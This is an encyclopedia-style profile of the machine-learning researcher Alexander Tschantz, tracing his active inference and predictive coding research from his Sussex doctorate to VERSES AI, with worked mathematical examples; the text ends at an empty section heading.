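# Alexander Tschantz: active inference research from Sussex to VERSES AI

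## Career, collaborations and present role

Alexander (Alec) Tschantz is a researcher in machine learning and computational neuroscience. He earned his doctorate at the University of Sussex in England and then joined VERSES AI, a software company with a research lab in Los Angeles. He studies active inference, a theory from neuroscience that treats perceiving, learning and acting all as ways of working out, from incomplete evidence, what the world is like and what to do in it. Much of his work involves implementing the theory on a computer, sometimes as an agent that learns to control a simulated robot or play a game, and sometimes as a model of how the brain recognises what it sees.

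His current role is unclear. His last known employer is VERSES, which announced in *VERSES AI Announces New Strategic Direction* (June 2026) that it would give up AI research. As of December 2026, no known public document places him elsewhere.

### The theory he works on

An animal has to infer the state of the world from what it senses, such as light on the retina and pressure on the skin. Active inference assumes that it does this with a generative model, a probabilistic model of how hidden states of the world change and produce observations. *Beyond the Post Hoc User Study* (2026), which applies the theory to people looking at data visualisations, calls active inference "notoriously difficult to understand and implement". However, a small example is enough to show the core of the theory.

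Suppose someone wakes up and sees a wet street. Call the observation o, and call the hidden state s, which is either "it rained" or "it didn't". This person's generative model gives rain a probability of 0.2 on any given night. It gives a wet street a probability of 0.9 after rain and 0.1 without it (a street cleaner, say). The person's current belief about last night is a separate distribution, q(s), and the variational free energy of that belief is

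F = E_q[ln q(s) − ln p(o,s)]

Here E_q means an average over the possible states, weighted by each state's probability under the belief, and p(o,s) is the joint probability of the state and the observation under the model. If the person keeps the probability of rain at 20%, F is 1.86 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. If they raise it to 69%, as Bayes' rule prescribes, F drops to 1.35 nats.

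Changing the belief can't lower F any further. F always equals the distance between the belief and the correct Bayesian answer (the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is never negative) plus the surprisal, −ln p(o), which measures how improbable the observation was under the model. The wet street had a probability of 0.26, and −ln 0.26 is 1.35. So F is an upper bound on surprisal, and equals it when the belief is exactly right. F is useful because computing p(o) directly means summing over every state the world could be in, which is infeasible for anything much bigger than a toy model, whereas an agent can estimate F from its model and the belief it already holds.

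To lower the surprisal itself, the agent has to act to get different observations. In *Scaling active inference*, Tschantz, Baltieri and colleagues (2019) put an agent's goals inside its generative model as expectations. An animal's model gives high probability to blood at 37°C, so its temperature readings become improbable as it gets cold and probable again as it warms up. To choose between plans, the agent has to score observations it hasn't made yet. Active inference uses expected free energy for this, which is low for a plan that is likely to lead to preferred outcomes and information.

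In 2020, Tschantz and three colleagues published a reply to one version of a well-known objection to active inference, that a creature which avoids surprise should find a dark, quiet room and stay there. The creature's preferences already answer much of this objection, because starving in the dark would be very surprising to an animal whose model expects food.

Active inference is the part of the free energy principle that deals with agents that have beliefs and make plans. The principle, proposed by Karl Friston, a neuroscientist at University College London, is the much broader claim that any system that persists and keeps itself separate from its surroundings will look mathematically as if it infers the causes of what it senses. Beren Millidge (2021), in *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience*, illustrates this separation with a brain and a bacillus.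 The "as if" matters more for the bacillus, because the claim doesn't require it to calculate anything. An engineer can use active inference to build an agent without deciding whether the broader principle is true of bacilli.

People disagree rather strongly about the principle. In the abstract for the University of Twente's *Philosophy Colloquium Lecture* (2026), Maxwell Ramstead, who worked with Tschantz at VERSES, traced its spread from a theory of how the cortex responds to stimuli into fields as distant as immunology and narrative psychology. He wrote that it has "many zealous proponents, as well as many detractors" and, though on the whole an advocate himself, acknowledged that in some respects it has yet to live up to the hype.

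### Doctoral research at Sussex

By 2019 Tschantz was a doctoral student at Sussex, in both the Sackler Centre for Consciousness Science and the Evolutionary and Adaptive Systems group (EASy), which belongs to the computing side of the university. Tschantz and colleagues credit his studentship to the Dr. Mortimer and Theresa Sackler Foundation and Sussex's School of Engineering and Informatics. According to a short biography from this period, Guerilla Science's *Alexander Tschantz*, he studied whether the brain is a prediction machine, and at the FutureFest festival he took part in a film installation and discussed the audience's questions about how they perceive reality.

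Two senior researchers co-wrote most of Tschantz's work. One is Anil Seth, who in *About me* gives his post as Professor of Cognitive and Computational Neuroscience at Sussex and director of its Centre for Consciousness Science. In *Research*, Seth argues that all conscious experience has its roots in predictive models that serve to keep the body alive. Active inference is a theory of how such a model could drive behaviour, which connects his study of consciousness to algorithms that balance pendulums. He lists new machine learning algorithms based on active inference as one strand of his group's research, in collaboration with Christopher Buckley, Tschantz, Millidge and Will Yun-Farnborough.

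According to his lab, Buckley took a physics degree at Edinburgh and a master's at Sussex, worked in the computer games industry for several years, and then did a doctorate in cognitive robotics at Southampton. After a postdoctoral post at the RIKEN institute in Japan, he returned to Sussex as a lecturer in 2014 and became Professor of Neural Computation in 2022. He and Seth had worked on the free energy principle before Tschantz's first papers, and published a mathematical review of it with two co-authors in 2017.

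The catalogue entry for Tschantz's doctoral thesis names no supervisors, but they were probably Seth and Buckley. Both co-authored each of his first two papers, and he was a member of both their groups.

Those first two papers reflect the interests of the two groups. *Learning action-oriented models through active inference*, a 2019 preprint published in *PLoS Computational Biology* in April 2020, concerns what a living agent needs to represent about its world to act well. *Scaling active inference*, from November 2019, concerns whether the theory can compete on standard control tasks from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to maximise reward. Its second author was Manuel Baltieri, who belonged to EASy and to RIKEN. The University of Sussex's *Alex Tschantz* profile also lists papers on less closely related topics. He worked with Axel Constant, the philosopher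 Andy Clark and others on how people pick up culturally patterned styles of attention (2021), and with Giovanni Pezzulo and others on simulations of how an organism regulates its internal state (2022).

Tschantz's PhD thesis in Informatics is *From Bayesian principles to Bayesian processes* (Tschantz, 2023). Sussex posted it online on 10 June 2023 but may have awarded the degree earlier. The "principle" in the title is Friston's, which by then had become mathematics that no experiment could refute. The "processes" are particular mechanisms that an experiment could show to be wrong. Tschantz asks how to get from the principle to such mechanisms and tries four routes: learning agents, representations geared to action, an eye-tracking study of how people seek information, and a learning algorithm that a brain might plausibly use.

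### Millidge and Friston

Tschantz's closest collaborator during his Sussex years was Beren Millidge, a doctoral student at Edinburgh whose supervisor, Richard Shillcock, let him work on topics far from Shillcock's own research plans. In *A Retrospective on Active Inference* (2024), Millidge recalls that he was initially very excited by the theory, which seemed to offer a way around some shortcomings of reinforcement learning. At the time, it could solve only "fairly trivial" problems in grid worlds, where an agent moves between squares on a small board. Millidge wanted to borrow deep neural networks from reinforcement learning and see how far the theory would scale.

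Tschantz and Millidge seem to have arrived at the same idea separately, a few months apart. Millidge's paper on it appeared in July 2019, and *Scaling active inference*, by Tschantz and colleagues, followed in November. It cites Millidge's paper as earlier work and presents its own advance as an agent that tracks its model's uncertainty and acts to reduce it.

Millidge then spent a year at Sussex as a guest of the Sackler Centre and EASy. In his thesis acknowledgements, he thanks Buckley, Seth and Tschantz, a fellow student, for hosting him and writes that without their mentorship "I would not be half the researcher I am today". He doesn't date the visit, but the joint papers start in 2020 and the thesis is from 2021, which suggests he was there around 2019 or 2020.

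Millidge co-wrote most of the papers that Tschantz lists on his website, which stops at 2020. The two also share first authorship of *Hybrid Predictive Coding*, a model of perception that they released with Seth and Buckley in April 2022. Their opinions of active inference may have diverged since. By 2024 Millidge thought that it "differs relatively little from classical reinforcement learning" and that the neuroscience evidence for it was fairly weak, although he still considered it worth having studied.

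Tschantz has worked with Friston since at least 2020, when the two of them, Millidge and three others wrote a simulation of anticipatory emotion. In May 2022 they published pymdp, a Python library for building active inference agents in worlds with a finite set of states. Conor Heins led that project, and Tschantz is listed as last author. Heins was already part of their circle, and Millidge thanks him for many conversations about the free energy principle. Friston, Tschantz, Buckley and others later wrote *Supervised structure learning* (2024), which the University of Sussex lists among its researchers' publications. By then, all of these people had worked for the same company.

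### VERSES and the end of its research

VERSES AI was the main attempt to make a business out of active inference. Gabriel René and Dan Mapes founded the company, and its shares traded publicly. Its flagship product, Genius, was software meant to give companies reliable predictions and decisions under uncertainty. VERSES also funded a lab that published basic research on the free energy principle.

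The VERSES Research Lab (2022) web page lists fifteen members as of November 2022, including Tschantz, Friston, Buckley, Millidge, Heins and Ramstead. A month later, *Designing Ecosystems of Intelligence from First Principles* (Friston, Ramstead and colleagues, 2022) gave VERSES as Tschantz's only affiliation and listed Buckley under both VERSES and Sussex. Tschantz had therefore joined VERSES by November 2022, at least half a year before his thesis went online. He may have joined earlier, since the lab includes *Hybrid Predictive Coding*, from April 2022, among its publications, but this is weak evidence because a lab can claim a new member's older work. The lab's page and the papers don't give his job title.

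Tschantz remained connected to the Sussex network after joining VERSES. The lab advertised its strong connections to EASy, and VERSES funded a doctoral student in the Buckley Lab. The lab's members did not all hold the same views. In spring 2022 several of them published comments on *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, a paper by Miguel Aguilera, Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley that questions how widely the principle applies. Tschantz's research at the company included proposals for how large numbers of agents could share their beliefs, and *AXIOM*, an agent that learns simple video games.

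VERSES was in visible financial trouble by late 2025. In a company newsletter from around that time, René announced new investment from Sorbie Bornholm and an internal restructure around financial services, smart cities and robotics, areas where VERSES already had customers. According to BriefGlance's summary of company news, *VERSES AI Cuts Workforce in Half to Sharpen Focus on Core Markets*, the company cut about 50% of its workforce, including some employees it had already furloughed, and some executives deferred their salaries. This undated item is the only source for the 50% figure. It must predate February 2026, because René was still chief executive.

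That month, René and Mapes resigned and left the board for personal reasons, according to *VERSES AI Inc. Announces Management Changes* (2026). David Scott, a former interim marketing chief at Amazon Web Services, became interim chief executive. He said he planned to turn the company's research into products and earn money from them soon, beginning with finance.

It lasted about four months. On 18 June 2026 VERSES AI said it intended to discontinue AI research and development and look for another business. The board cited limited capital, poor market conditions, the state of the product and the time it would take to bring in revenue. Scott said the company had faced "extreme liquidity constraints" when he arrived, and that attempts to raise funds, merge and sell assets had all failed. The president and the chief technology officer resigned after disagreements with the board over, among other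 matters, some employees' unpaid wages. Friston resigned as chief science officer at the same time, and VERSES gave no reason for his departure.

The announcement names no other scientists, so it doesn't show when Tschantz left or whether he had already gone in the earlier cuts. He was certainly still at VERSES in May 2025, when *AXIOM* (2025) gave his email address there as one of three contacts. His University of Sussex profile, still online in July 2026 with the title Associate Research Fellow, is more likely a leftover from before the move than a sign that he returned. Its newest publication dates from 2022, and the Buckley Lab, the obvious place for him to return to, did not include him on its team page in September 2025. Other alumni of the lab are easier to trace. Ramstead, for example, appeared in September 2026 as co-founder of Noumenal Labs.

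## Agents that seek information as well as reward

Until about 2019, researchers had mostly tried active inference on very small problems. In a 2016 paper, *Active inference and learning*, Friston and colleagues listed some of them: an urn task, trust games from behavioural economics, two-move mazes, and the mountain car, an engineering benchmark in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. The usual method was to score every possible plan. That works when an agent has a few actions and looks a few steps ahead, but a robot that can push a joint with any amount of force has infinitely many plans.

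Reinforcement learning agents could handle much larger tasks than active inference agents, but they explored poorly when reward was rare. Many explored by adding random noise to their actions. If the only reward is at the top of a hill, such an agent may never get there and so has nothing to learn from. Some researchers got better results by also rewarding agents for gaining information, but they usually added this bonus only because it seemed to help. Active inference appeared to offer a single objective that already included an incentive to gain information. Tschantz's early papers tried to make that objective work on larger tasks.

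### Expected free energy

The objective is expected free energy. For a plan π it is

G(π) = −E[ln p̃(o)] − E[KL(q(s|o) ‖ q(s|π))]

Both averages are over the observations o that the agent predicts if it follows the plan. The distribution p̃(o) represents the agent's preferences by assigning high probability to outcomes it wants, so −E[ln p̃(o)] is low when the plan will probably bring them about. The other average, the information gain, measures how much the agent expects the observation to change its belief about the hidden state s. The agent picks the plan with the lowest G.

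Suppose an agent has two levers. Lever A pays out half the time, and the agent knows this. Lever B either always pays or never pays, and the agent gives these equal odds. Its preferences are 0.8 for a reward and 0.2 for none. As far as it can tell, either lever has a 50% chance of paying on the next pull, so both get the same score on preference:

−(0.5 ln 0.8 + 0.5 ln 0.2) = 0.916

But one pull of B shows which kind of lever it is, taking the agent from even odds to certainty, a gain of ln 2, or 0.693 nats. The agent learns nothing from another pull of A. A's expected free energy is therefore 0.916 and B's is 0.223, so the agent tries B. If that pull is rewarded, the agent keeps pulling B; otherwise it goes back to A, having wasted one pull.

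An agent that considered only its preferences would have no reason to choose either lever over the other. If A gave a reward 60% of the time, it would always pull A and never find out about B.

A's next outcome is as unpredictable as B's, but it provides no information gain because it won't change what the agent believes. An agent that seeks whatever it can't predict may end up watching random noise, which researchers call the TV problem. In *Scaling active inference* (2019), Tschantz and colleagues give this as a reason to prefer information gain.

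### The algorithm

Unlike the agent with the levers, which already has a model of them, an agent controlling a simulated robot has to learn its model, and it can't list every plan. *Scaling active inference* dealt with both problems, and *Reinforcement Learning through Active Inference* (Tschantz, Millidge and colleagues, 2020) refined the method.

The agent first acts at random, for five episodes in the 2019 version and one in the 2020 version. It uses the resulting data to train one neural network to predict the next state from the current state and action, and another to predict the reward.

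The agent also has to estimate where its predictions are unreliable. The 2019 agent uses a Bayesian neural network, which holds a probability distribution over each of its connection weights. It draws five sets of weights and gets five slightly different predictions. The 2020 version instead uses an ensemble of separate networks, each trained on different batches of the data. In both versions, the predictions agree where the agent has plenty of experience and diverge where it has little, so going where they diverge would show which of them is right. The agent estimates information gain as the entropy (roughly, the spread) of the pooled prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. The subtraction removes randomness in the world itself, so a lever like A would score zero.

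The agent chooses each action using the cross-entropy method, which searches by repeated sampling. The 2019 agent draws 1,000 random plans, each 12 steps long, runs them through its model and scores each one by its predicted reward and information gain. It keeps the best 100, draws another 1,000 plans resembling those, and continues for ten rounds. Then it carries out only the first action, sees what happens and plans again. The 2020 agent looks 30 steps ahead but samples only 700 plans per round, keeps the best 70 and stops after seven rounds. After each episode, the agent adds the new data to its store and trains again.

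The agent treats reward as one more observation. Its preferences are a probability distribution rather than a number to maximise, so they could also favour a moderate temperature or a mixture of outcomes. Neither paper made much use of this freedom. The 2019 agent favours larger predicted rewards, and the 2020 agent's preference is a bell curve centred on the largest reward available.

The 2020 agent minimises the "free energy of the expected future", a quantity closely related to expected free energy. The two differ by a term that measures how random the outcomes are. The reward model gave every prediction the same variance, so this term was constant and both quantities would have ranked the plans in the same order.

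### Results on control tasks

The 2019 experiments tested exploration and reward-seeking separately. On the mountain car task, the full agent covered more of the possible positions and speeds in 100 epochs than agents that sought only reward, with or without added noise. Tschantz and colleagues then compared their agent with DDPG at balancing a pendulum and controlling a one-legged hopping robot. DDPG is a model-free algorithm, so it learns which actions bring reward without learning to predict the world. Their agent did well on both tasks in under 100 epochs, about a tenth of the experience that DDPG needed.

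Both tasks give plenty of feedback along the way, so the researchers switched off the information term and the distribution over weights for this comparison. That left a learned model and a planner, which reinforcement learning already had, so the tenfold saving isn't evidence that curiosity helps. The researchers acknowledge the overlap and concede that recasting such methods as active inference "by itself offers little practical benefit".

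The 2020 paper combined the drives for information and reward in one agent. On a mountain car task that gave a reward only at the goal, the agent reached optimal performance in a single trial. A reward-only version and a version that sought unpredictable transitions both failed on average. In Cup Catch, where the agent swings a cup to catch a ball attached to it, all three took about 20 episodes to learn the task, probably because random movements catch the ball often enough. On Half Cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, the agent did substantially better at both running and flipping than the model-free algorithm soft actor-critic (SAC) did after 100 episodes. In a maze with no reward, a four-legged robot covered more ground than one that moved at random.

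The mountain car is the best evidence for the information term, because the reward-only agent was identical except that it lacked that term. Half Cheetah is weaker evidence because its reward is frequent enough that the agent doesn't need to explore deliberately. Stopping at 100 episodes also favors an agent with a model, since model-free algorithms learn slowly and do best with a lot of data. In the maze, random movement is an easy baseline to beat. All these results are averages over four or five runs.

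Planning from scratch at every step is slow. In *Control as Hybrid Inference*, Tschantz, Millidge and colleagues (2020) used a fast learned policy to propose a plan and a slower planner to refine it. The planner mattered a lot early in training and hardly at all by the end. On Half Cheetah, the combination outperformed either component alone, though their planner scored lower than planners in earlier work.

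### Useful models that are not accurate

An agent that tries to learn everything will spend time on things that don't matter to it. Tschantz, Seth and Buckley (2020), in *Learning action-oriented models through active inference*, studied this problem using a simulated bacterium that has to find food by following a chemical gradient (chemotaxis). At each step the bacterium senses whether the concentration rises or falls in the direction it faces, then either runs forward or tumbles, which turns it in a random direction. It prefers rising concentrations but has to learn what running and tumbling do. The researchers wanted a task simple enough that they could analyse the learned models in detail, and did not intend it as realistic biology.

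They compared four ways of acting while learning: minimising expected free energy, pursuing preferences only, pursuing information only, and acting at random. They trained 300 models per strategy for each length of training. They then put each bacterium 400 units from the source for 1,000 steps, and had all of them choose actions by minimising expected free energy so that only the learned models differed.

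The bacteria that learned by minimizing expected free energy needed the least training to find the source. Those that learned by acting at random or by seeking information also found it, but needed more training. Those that pursued only their preferences barely improved however long they trained. After 4,000 steps of learning, 36% of them still showed no chemotaxis, and extending training to 10,000 steps made no difference.

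Tschantz and colleagues call this failure a "bad bootstrap". One failed model they examined contained the mistaken belief that tumbling was the better way to stay in a rising gradient, so the bacterium always tumbled and never collected the evidence about running that would have corrected that belief. When they gave a similarly bad model to an agent that minimised expected free energy, the agent also began by tumbling. But as it learned about tumbling, it had less left to learn from it. After about 900 steps running had the better score, so the agent tried running and discovered that it worked.

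Tschantz and colleagues measured how far each model was from an ideal one trained on unlimited data. The models of the random and information-seeking bacteria came closest. The bacteria that minimised expected free energy learned quickest, but their models were significantly less accurate because the bacteria spent most of their time running up the gradient. They learned more than any other group about the effects of running in a rising gradient, and less about everything else. When the researchers reversed the preferences, the bacteria specialised in running down the gradient instead.

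The paper concludes that such models support good behaviour partly because they depart from the truth. This seems a little too strong for the experiment, since the preference-only bacteria had the least accurate models and did worst. An agent does better when its model's errors are in places it rarely visits. The claim does hold in a more theoretical sense, since an active inference agent's model overstates how often good things happen, and the agent then acts to make them happen that often.

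The bacterium's world was also too small to test information-seeking properly. It had so few possible transitions that random actions produced models as accurate as those produced by deliberately seeking information. In a larger simulated world, information-seeking worked considerably better than random actions.

### Where the curiosity comes from

Other reinforcement learning agents already sought information, so the distinctive claim of active inference was that its agents do so because they minimise free energy. The usual argument is that an agent that minimises free energy now must also expect to choose plans that minimise it later, and that the quantity those plans minimise is supposedly expected free energy. Tschantz co-wrote a paper rebutting this argument, released as a preprint in 2020 and published in 2021.

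Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, start from the two parts of variational free energy. One measures how badly a belief accounts for the observation. The other, complexity, measures how far the belief has moved from what the agent thought beforehand. Minimising complexity makes sense in perception because it stops the agent from overreacting to a single observation. But information gain is the expected movement of belief, so extending variational free energy into the future with as few changes as possible gives a quantity that increases with information gain. They call this quantity the free energy of the future. An agent that minimised it would try to get what it wants while learning as little as possible.

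They then show that

expected free energy = free energy of the future − information gain

With the same preferences as before, the free energy of the future is 0.916 for both levers. B's better predictions offset the penalty for learning from it, so the agent has no reason to try B. Subtracting the 0.693 nats of information from B gives the 0.223 that made the agent curious. The curiosity therefore comes from including this subtraction in the definition.

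Variational free energy is an upper bound on surprisal, and *Scaling active inference* presented expected free energy as the same kind of bound on expected surprisal. Millidge and colleagues find that expected free energy is a lower bound when the agent's inference is accurate. The agent can then lower expected free energy by widening the gap between it and the expected surprisal it is meant to track.

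Their proposed replacement is the free energy of the expected future, which the 2020 control agent had used. It is the divergence between the agent's predicted future and its preferred one. It keeps the information term and becomes ordinary variational free energy once an observation arrives, so a single objective covers both perception and planning. They acknowledge that it also favours outcomes that are merely random. In the lever example, its value is 0.223 for both levers, because A's randomness counts as much in its favour as B's informativeness does.

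As the paper says, none of this means that people should stop using expected free energy. The paper covers only discrete-time models and leaves open whether a better derivation exists in continuous time.

Some defenders reply by deriving expected free energy from the physics of systems that settle into a steady state. Millidge and colleagues answer that this argument starts from a different free energy, which leaves open why an agent should minimise that one. *Active inference and artificial reasoning* (2025) restates a more common defence, which treats low expected free energy as a prior belief that the agent has about its own future actions. The result combines Bayesian decision theory, which picks the action with the best expected outcome, with optimal experimental design, which picks the most informative measurement. That's a good reason to build agents this way, but it doesn't show that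 everything that minimises variational free energy must hold such a prior.

Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries (2026) reply most directly, in *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*. They keep variational free energy unchanged and add what they call epistemic priors to the generative model. These priors raise the probability of plans that keep many states possible, of states that produce clear observations, and of observations that are informative about the model's parameters. They prove that with these priors, variational free energy equals the average expected free energy of the agent's plans, plus a complexity term and a constant. Planning then becomes the same kind of calculation as perception. Their agent also solved DoorKey-8x8, a grid world that it can see only part of at a time. This world was too large for earlier methods that store their models as tables.

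This answers the complaint that planning needs an objective of its own, but it is less clear that it answers the question in the title of *Whence the Expected Free Energy?* Nuijten and colleagues choose the epistemic priors to produce expected free energy, so curiosity is still built in, now as part of the model. The priors are also unusual because they depend on beliefs the agent is still working out. *Parameter Learning in Active Inference via Variational Message Passing* (2026) extends the approach to agents that learn more of their model, which requires a further correction to stop variational free energy from rewarding actions chosen at random.

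### How later work treats these methods

In *Distributional Active Inference* (2026), Akgül, Baykal and colleagues cite Tschantz's work among efforts that "largely rederived familiar information-theoretic exploration heuristics". They add that active inference has yet to bring major practical gains to the best reinforcement learning methods. They were introducing a competing method that doesn't learn to predict the next state, so they had some reason to stress the contrast. But their verdict fits the experiments above, where much of the advantage came from having a model and a planner.

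Active inference researchers still use the basic idea. *Active inference for action-unaware agents* (2025) notes that in all the rival accounts of planning, agents score plans with some kind of expected free energy, although its experiments are simple navigation tasks.

Researchers have also turned to the agent's preferences, which Tschantz's control papers took more or less directly from the reward. In the lever example, if A gave a reward three times in four, an agent with a preference of 0.8 for reward would still try B, but one with a preference of 0.99 would stay with A. Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025), in *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, say that the field has hardly studied how to choose preferences. They trained agents to cross a three-by-three grid. Agents with a firm goal for every step all succeeded from the eighth episode on, but learned less about how the grid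 worked. Agents with only a final goal made more mistakes but eventually found all six routes.

Continuous control, the kind of task Tschantz wanted to reach in 2019, is still underdeveloped. *JAXbounce* (2026), which introduces a Pong-like test game, attributes this mainly to the lack of a shared benchmark. The standard control tasks suit reinforcement learning, but don't directly test whether an agent plans around its own uncertainty or explores to reduce it.

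## Models of perception and the limits of the free energy principle

Tschantz built his control agents to perform well rather than to resemble a brain. Over the same years, he also worked on models of how a brain might perceive and learn. Most of these were versions of predictive coding, a theory in which each layer of the brain's visual system predicts the activity of the layer below and uses the error to correct itself. Predictive coding is also a learning algorithm that can train an artificial neural network.

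### Predictive coding in two layers

Suppose the lower layer is a single unit that registers the width of an object's image, and the upper layer is a single unit whose activity, μ, represents a belief about the object's size. A connection of strength θ = 2 turns this belief into a prediction that the image will be 2μ wide. Before any image arrives, μ is 1, the usual size of objects in this example. Then an image of width x = 4 appears.

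The prediction was 2, so the prediction error is 2. Raising μ shrinks this error but creates another, the gap between μ and the usual size. If both errors have a variance of one, variational free energy is half the sum of their squares plus a constant, so reducing the errors and reducing free energy are the same thing. Each step changes the belief by

Δμ = κ[θ(x − θμ) − (μ − 1)]

With a step size κ of 0.1, the belief goes from 1 to 1.4, 1.6 and 1.7, and settles at 1.8, which is the compromise that Bayes' rule gives. Both errors remain, because the prediction is now 3.6 and the belief is 0.8 above the usual size.

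Only then does the network learn, by changing the connection:

Δθ = α(x − θμ)μ

With a learning rate α of 0.1, θ rises from 2 to 2.072, and the same belief would now predict a width of 3.73. The rule multiplies the error at one end of the connection by the activity at the other. Neuroscientists call such rules local and Hebbian, and find them plausible because both quantities are available at the synapse. In larger networks with many layers, each layer's "usual" value comes from the prediction of the layer above.

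### Fast and slow perception

The standard algorithm takes many rounds of activity up and down the layers to settle on a belief. This seems too slow to explain how people can recognise many objects within about 150 milliseconds. The algorithm also starts from scratch every time, even with an image it has processed before.

Tschantz, Millidge and colleagues (2022), in *Hybrid Predictive Coding*, propose that the brain uses two kinds of inference. Iterative inference is the step-by-step settling described above. Amortised inference uses a learned function to go from the image to a belief in one pass. It is fast, but it uses the same function for every image, so it is less accurate on any particular one, and it can't take context into account. Tschantz's hybrid control agent had a similar division of labour between its learned policy and its planner. (The preprint lists him under VERSES as well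 as Sussex, so his link with the company probably goes back to the spring of 2022.)

The hybrid network adds bottom-up connections to the usual top-down ones. When an image appears, activity passes up through them and gives every layer a first guess. If the bottom-up connection in the example above had a strength of 0.4, an image of width 4 would give a first guess of 1.6. Iterative inference would start there instead of at 1, and again settle at 1.8. The network would then adjust its top-down connection as before, and its bottom-up connection to reduce the gap of 0.2 between the first guess and the refined belief. After enough images, the first guess is close to the belief that iteration would reach. Because the refined beliefs serve as training targets for the bottom-up connections, nobody has to supply correct beliefs for the middle layers.

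The researchers tested the network on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. The network had a bottom layer of 784 units, one per pixel, then two layers of 500 units, and a top layer of ten units, one per digit. During training, they fixed the top layer to the correct label and the bottom layer to the image. To classify a new image, they fixed only the image and read off the most active unit in the top layer. When they fixed only the label, the network generated an image of a digit.

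With 100 iterations per image, the hybrid classified digits about as accurately as standard predictive coding and generated them equally well. Reducing the number of iterations left the hybrid mostly unaffected but impaired the standard network. At 50 iterations, the standard network kept up for a while and then started to decline. At 25, it got steadily worse as training went on, and at 10 it failed to learn at all.

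In another test, the iterations stopped once the prediction errors fell below a threshold. The hybrid needed fewer and fewer iterations, until the first pass was enough. The researchers then trained a network on the lower digits and switched it to the higher ones. The number of iterations rose sharply because the first guesses were poor and left large errors to remove. The network therefore uses more computation on unfamiliar images without a separate mechanism to detect them.

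The slow process also helped when data were scarce. With only 100 training images, the full network still classified well, but its bottom-up pass alone did much worse.

Handwritten digits are a weak test of a theory about ambiguity and context, since most are easy to read. Accuracy was also somewhat below the usual level for MNIST, which the researchers attributed to the network being built to generate images. They compared the hybrid only with standard predictive coding and with its own first pass.

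Tschantz and colleagues identify the model's first pass with the brain's "feedforward sweep", the initial burst of activity that is enough to recognise a familiar object or get the gist of a scene. They identify iterative inference with the later recurrent activity, which helps with objects that are partly hidden or degraded. They point to brain imaging from 2018 that found more recurrent activity in harder visual tasks. The model accounts for this result but did not predict it in advance, since it was released four years later. They also suggest, more tentatively, that the two processes might explain why taking in a scene at a glance feels different from examining its details.

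### Learning without backpropagation

Most artificial neural networks learn by backpropagation, which works backwards from the output error to find how much each connection contributed to it. Many neuroscientists doubt that the brain could do this. A neuron would need information about its effects on distant neurons, and the error would have to travel back through connections exactly as strong as the forward ones.

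In 2017 James Whittington and Rafal Bogacz showed that predictive coding could approximate backpropagation in simple layered networks. Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Predictive Coding Approximates Backprop along Arbitrary Computation Graphs*, extended the result to any loop-free calculation made of differentiable steps. *Neural Computation* published the paper in 2022.

Here the predictions run from input to output. Suppose an input of 1 passes through a weight of 2 to a hidden unit, giving it a value of 2, and then through a weight of 3 to give an output of 6. The correct output is 7, so the output error is 1. Raising the hidden value by a small amount raises the output by three times as much, so backprop assigns the hidden unit an error of 3.

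Predictive coding reaches the same number by fixing the output at 7 and letting the hidden value move. The output error pushes the value up with a force of 3 × 1, while the unit's own error, its distance from the predicted 2, pulls it back. The two forces balance when this second error is 3. The network then changes its weights exactly as backprop would. Millidge and colleagues compare the errors to tension in a chain. Backprop passes the tension along link by link from one end, while predictive coding lets the whole chain settle until every link has the right tension.

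This depends on what *Predictive Coding* (2021), a review by Millidge, Seth and Buckley, calls the fixed prediction assumption. The network has to keep using its original predictions while the values change. If it recalculates the output prediction as they change, the hidden value in the example settles at 2.3, and the errors are 0.3 and 0.1 instead of 3 and 1. Without the assumption, according to the review, the match with backprop holds for the first update step. An exact match also requires an ordinary forward pass at the start and enough iterations for the values to settle.

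The researchers trained an image classifier on three datasets harder than MNIST, a recurrent network to classify names by national origin, and an LSTM (a recurrent network with a more complicated memory) to predict the next character in Shakespeare. In each case the results were practically indistinguishable from those of backprop. The networks were small and well below the state of the art.

These networks also took much more computation to train. One iteration takes about as much as a full backward pass of backprop, and the image classifier needed about 100 iterations and the LSTM 200. In the main text the researchers expect that scaling up to designs such as transformers should be "relatively straightforward", but in an appendix they write that the overhead will always keep such networks behind the best in machine learning. The appendix is more convincing, because there is little reason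 to do a hundred times more computation on an ordinary computer for the same weight updates. The method makes more sense on hardware in which all the units could settle at once.

Although brains work in parallel, the researchers acknowledge that fifty cycles of activity would take too long for many responses an animal needs to survive, which makes a direct implementation in the brain unlikely. They also list features of their networks that don't look biological. The image classifier uses the same weights at every position in the image, and the recurrent networks have to store a whole sequence and then work through it backwards in time. The method also still needs backward connections that match the forward ones. In the example, the error reaches the hidden unit multiplied by 3, the strength of the forward weight.

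Later work has treated the slowness of predictive coding networks as a problem. It was one of the reasons for the hybrid model, and in February 2026 *Accelerated Predictive Coding Networks via Direct Kolen-Pollack Feedback Alignment* offered another way to make the networks faster.

### Learning how certain the weights are

An ordinary predictive coding network stores each weight as a single number, which does not show whether the weight was learned from one image or a million. *Bayesian Predictive Coding* (Tschantz, Koudahl and colleagues, 2025) replaces these numbers with a probability distribution over each layer's weights and noise level. The distribution narrows as evidence accumulates.

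The activities settle step by step, as before. The network then calculates the best distribution over the weights directly, instead of adjusting them in small steps. This is possible because the researchers chose a family of distributions (the matrix normal Wishart) that keeps its form when new data arrive. The update only adds up products of the activities at the two ends of each connection, so it remains local and Hebbian. Given the settled activities, it is exact if the network goes through the whole dataset before updating. With smaller batches, the network moves part of the way towards each batch's solution.

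On two small datasets that it processed whole, the new method converged within the first few passes, faster than either standard predictive coding or backprop. On MNIST, which it processed in batches, its accuracy was on average within 0.3% of theirs.

The researchers also compared it with Bayes by Backprop, a popular method for learning distributions over weights, on six regression datasets. Their method had lower prediction error on five. It gave the data a higher probability on four, most clearly on a wine dataset, where the average log probability was −2.49 against −8.93. It did worse on a yacht dataset, at 0.75 against 1.02.

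In simple synthetic tests, the Bayesian predictive coding network could distinguish uncertainty due to limited data from noise in the data. Tschantz's 2020 control agent needed an ensemble of networks to do this. A single Bayesian predictive coding network might be enough, though the paper doesn't test one in an agent.

The distributions require more computing resources as layers grow, and Tschantz and colleagues expect that larger networks will need approximations. The network also still settles slowly. Its activities remain single values, so it can represent uncertainty in its weights but not in its interpretation of the current input.

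### Models of people and bodies

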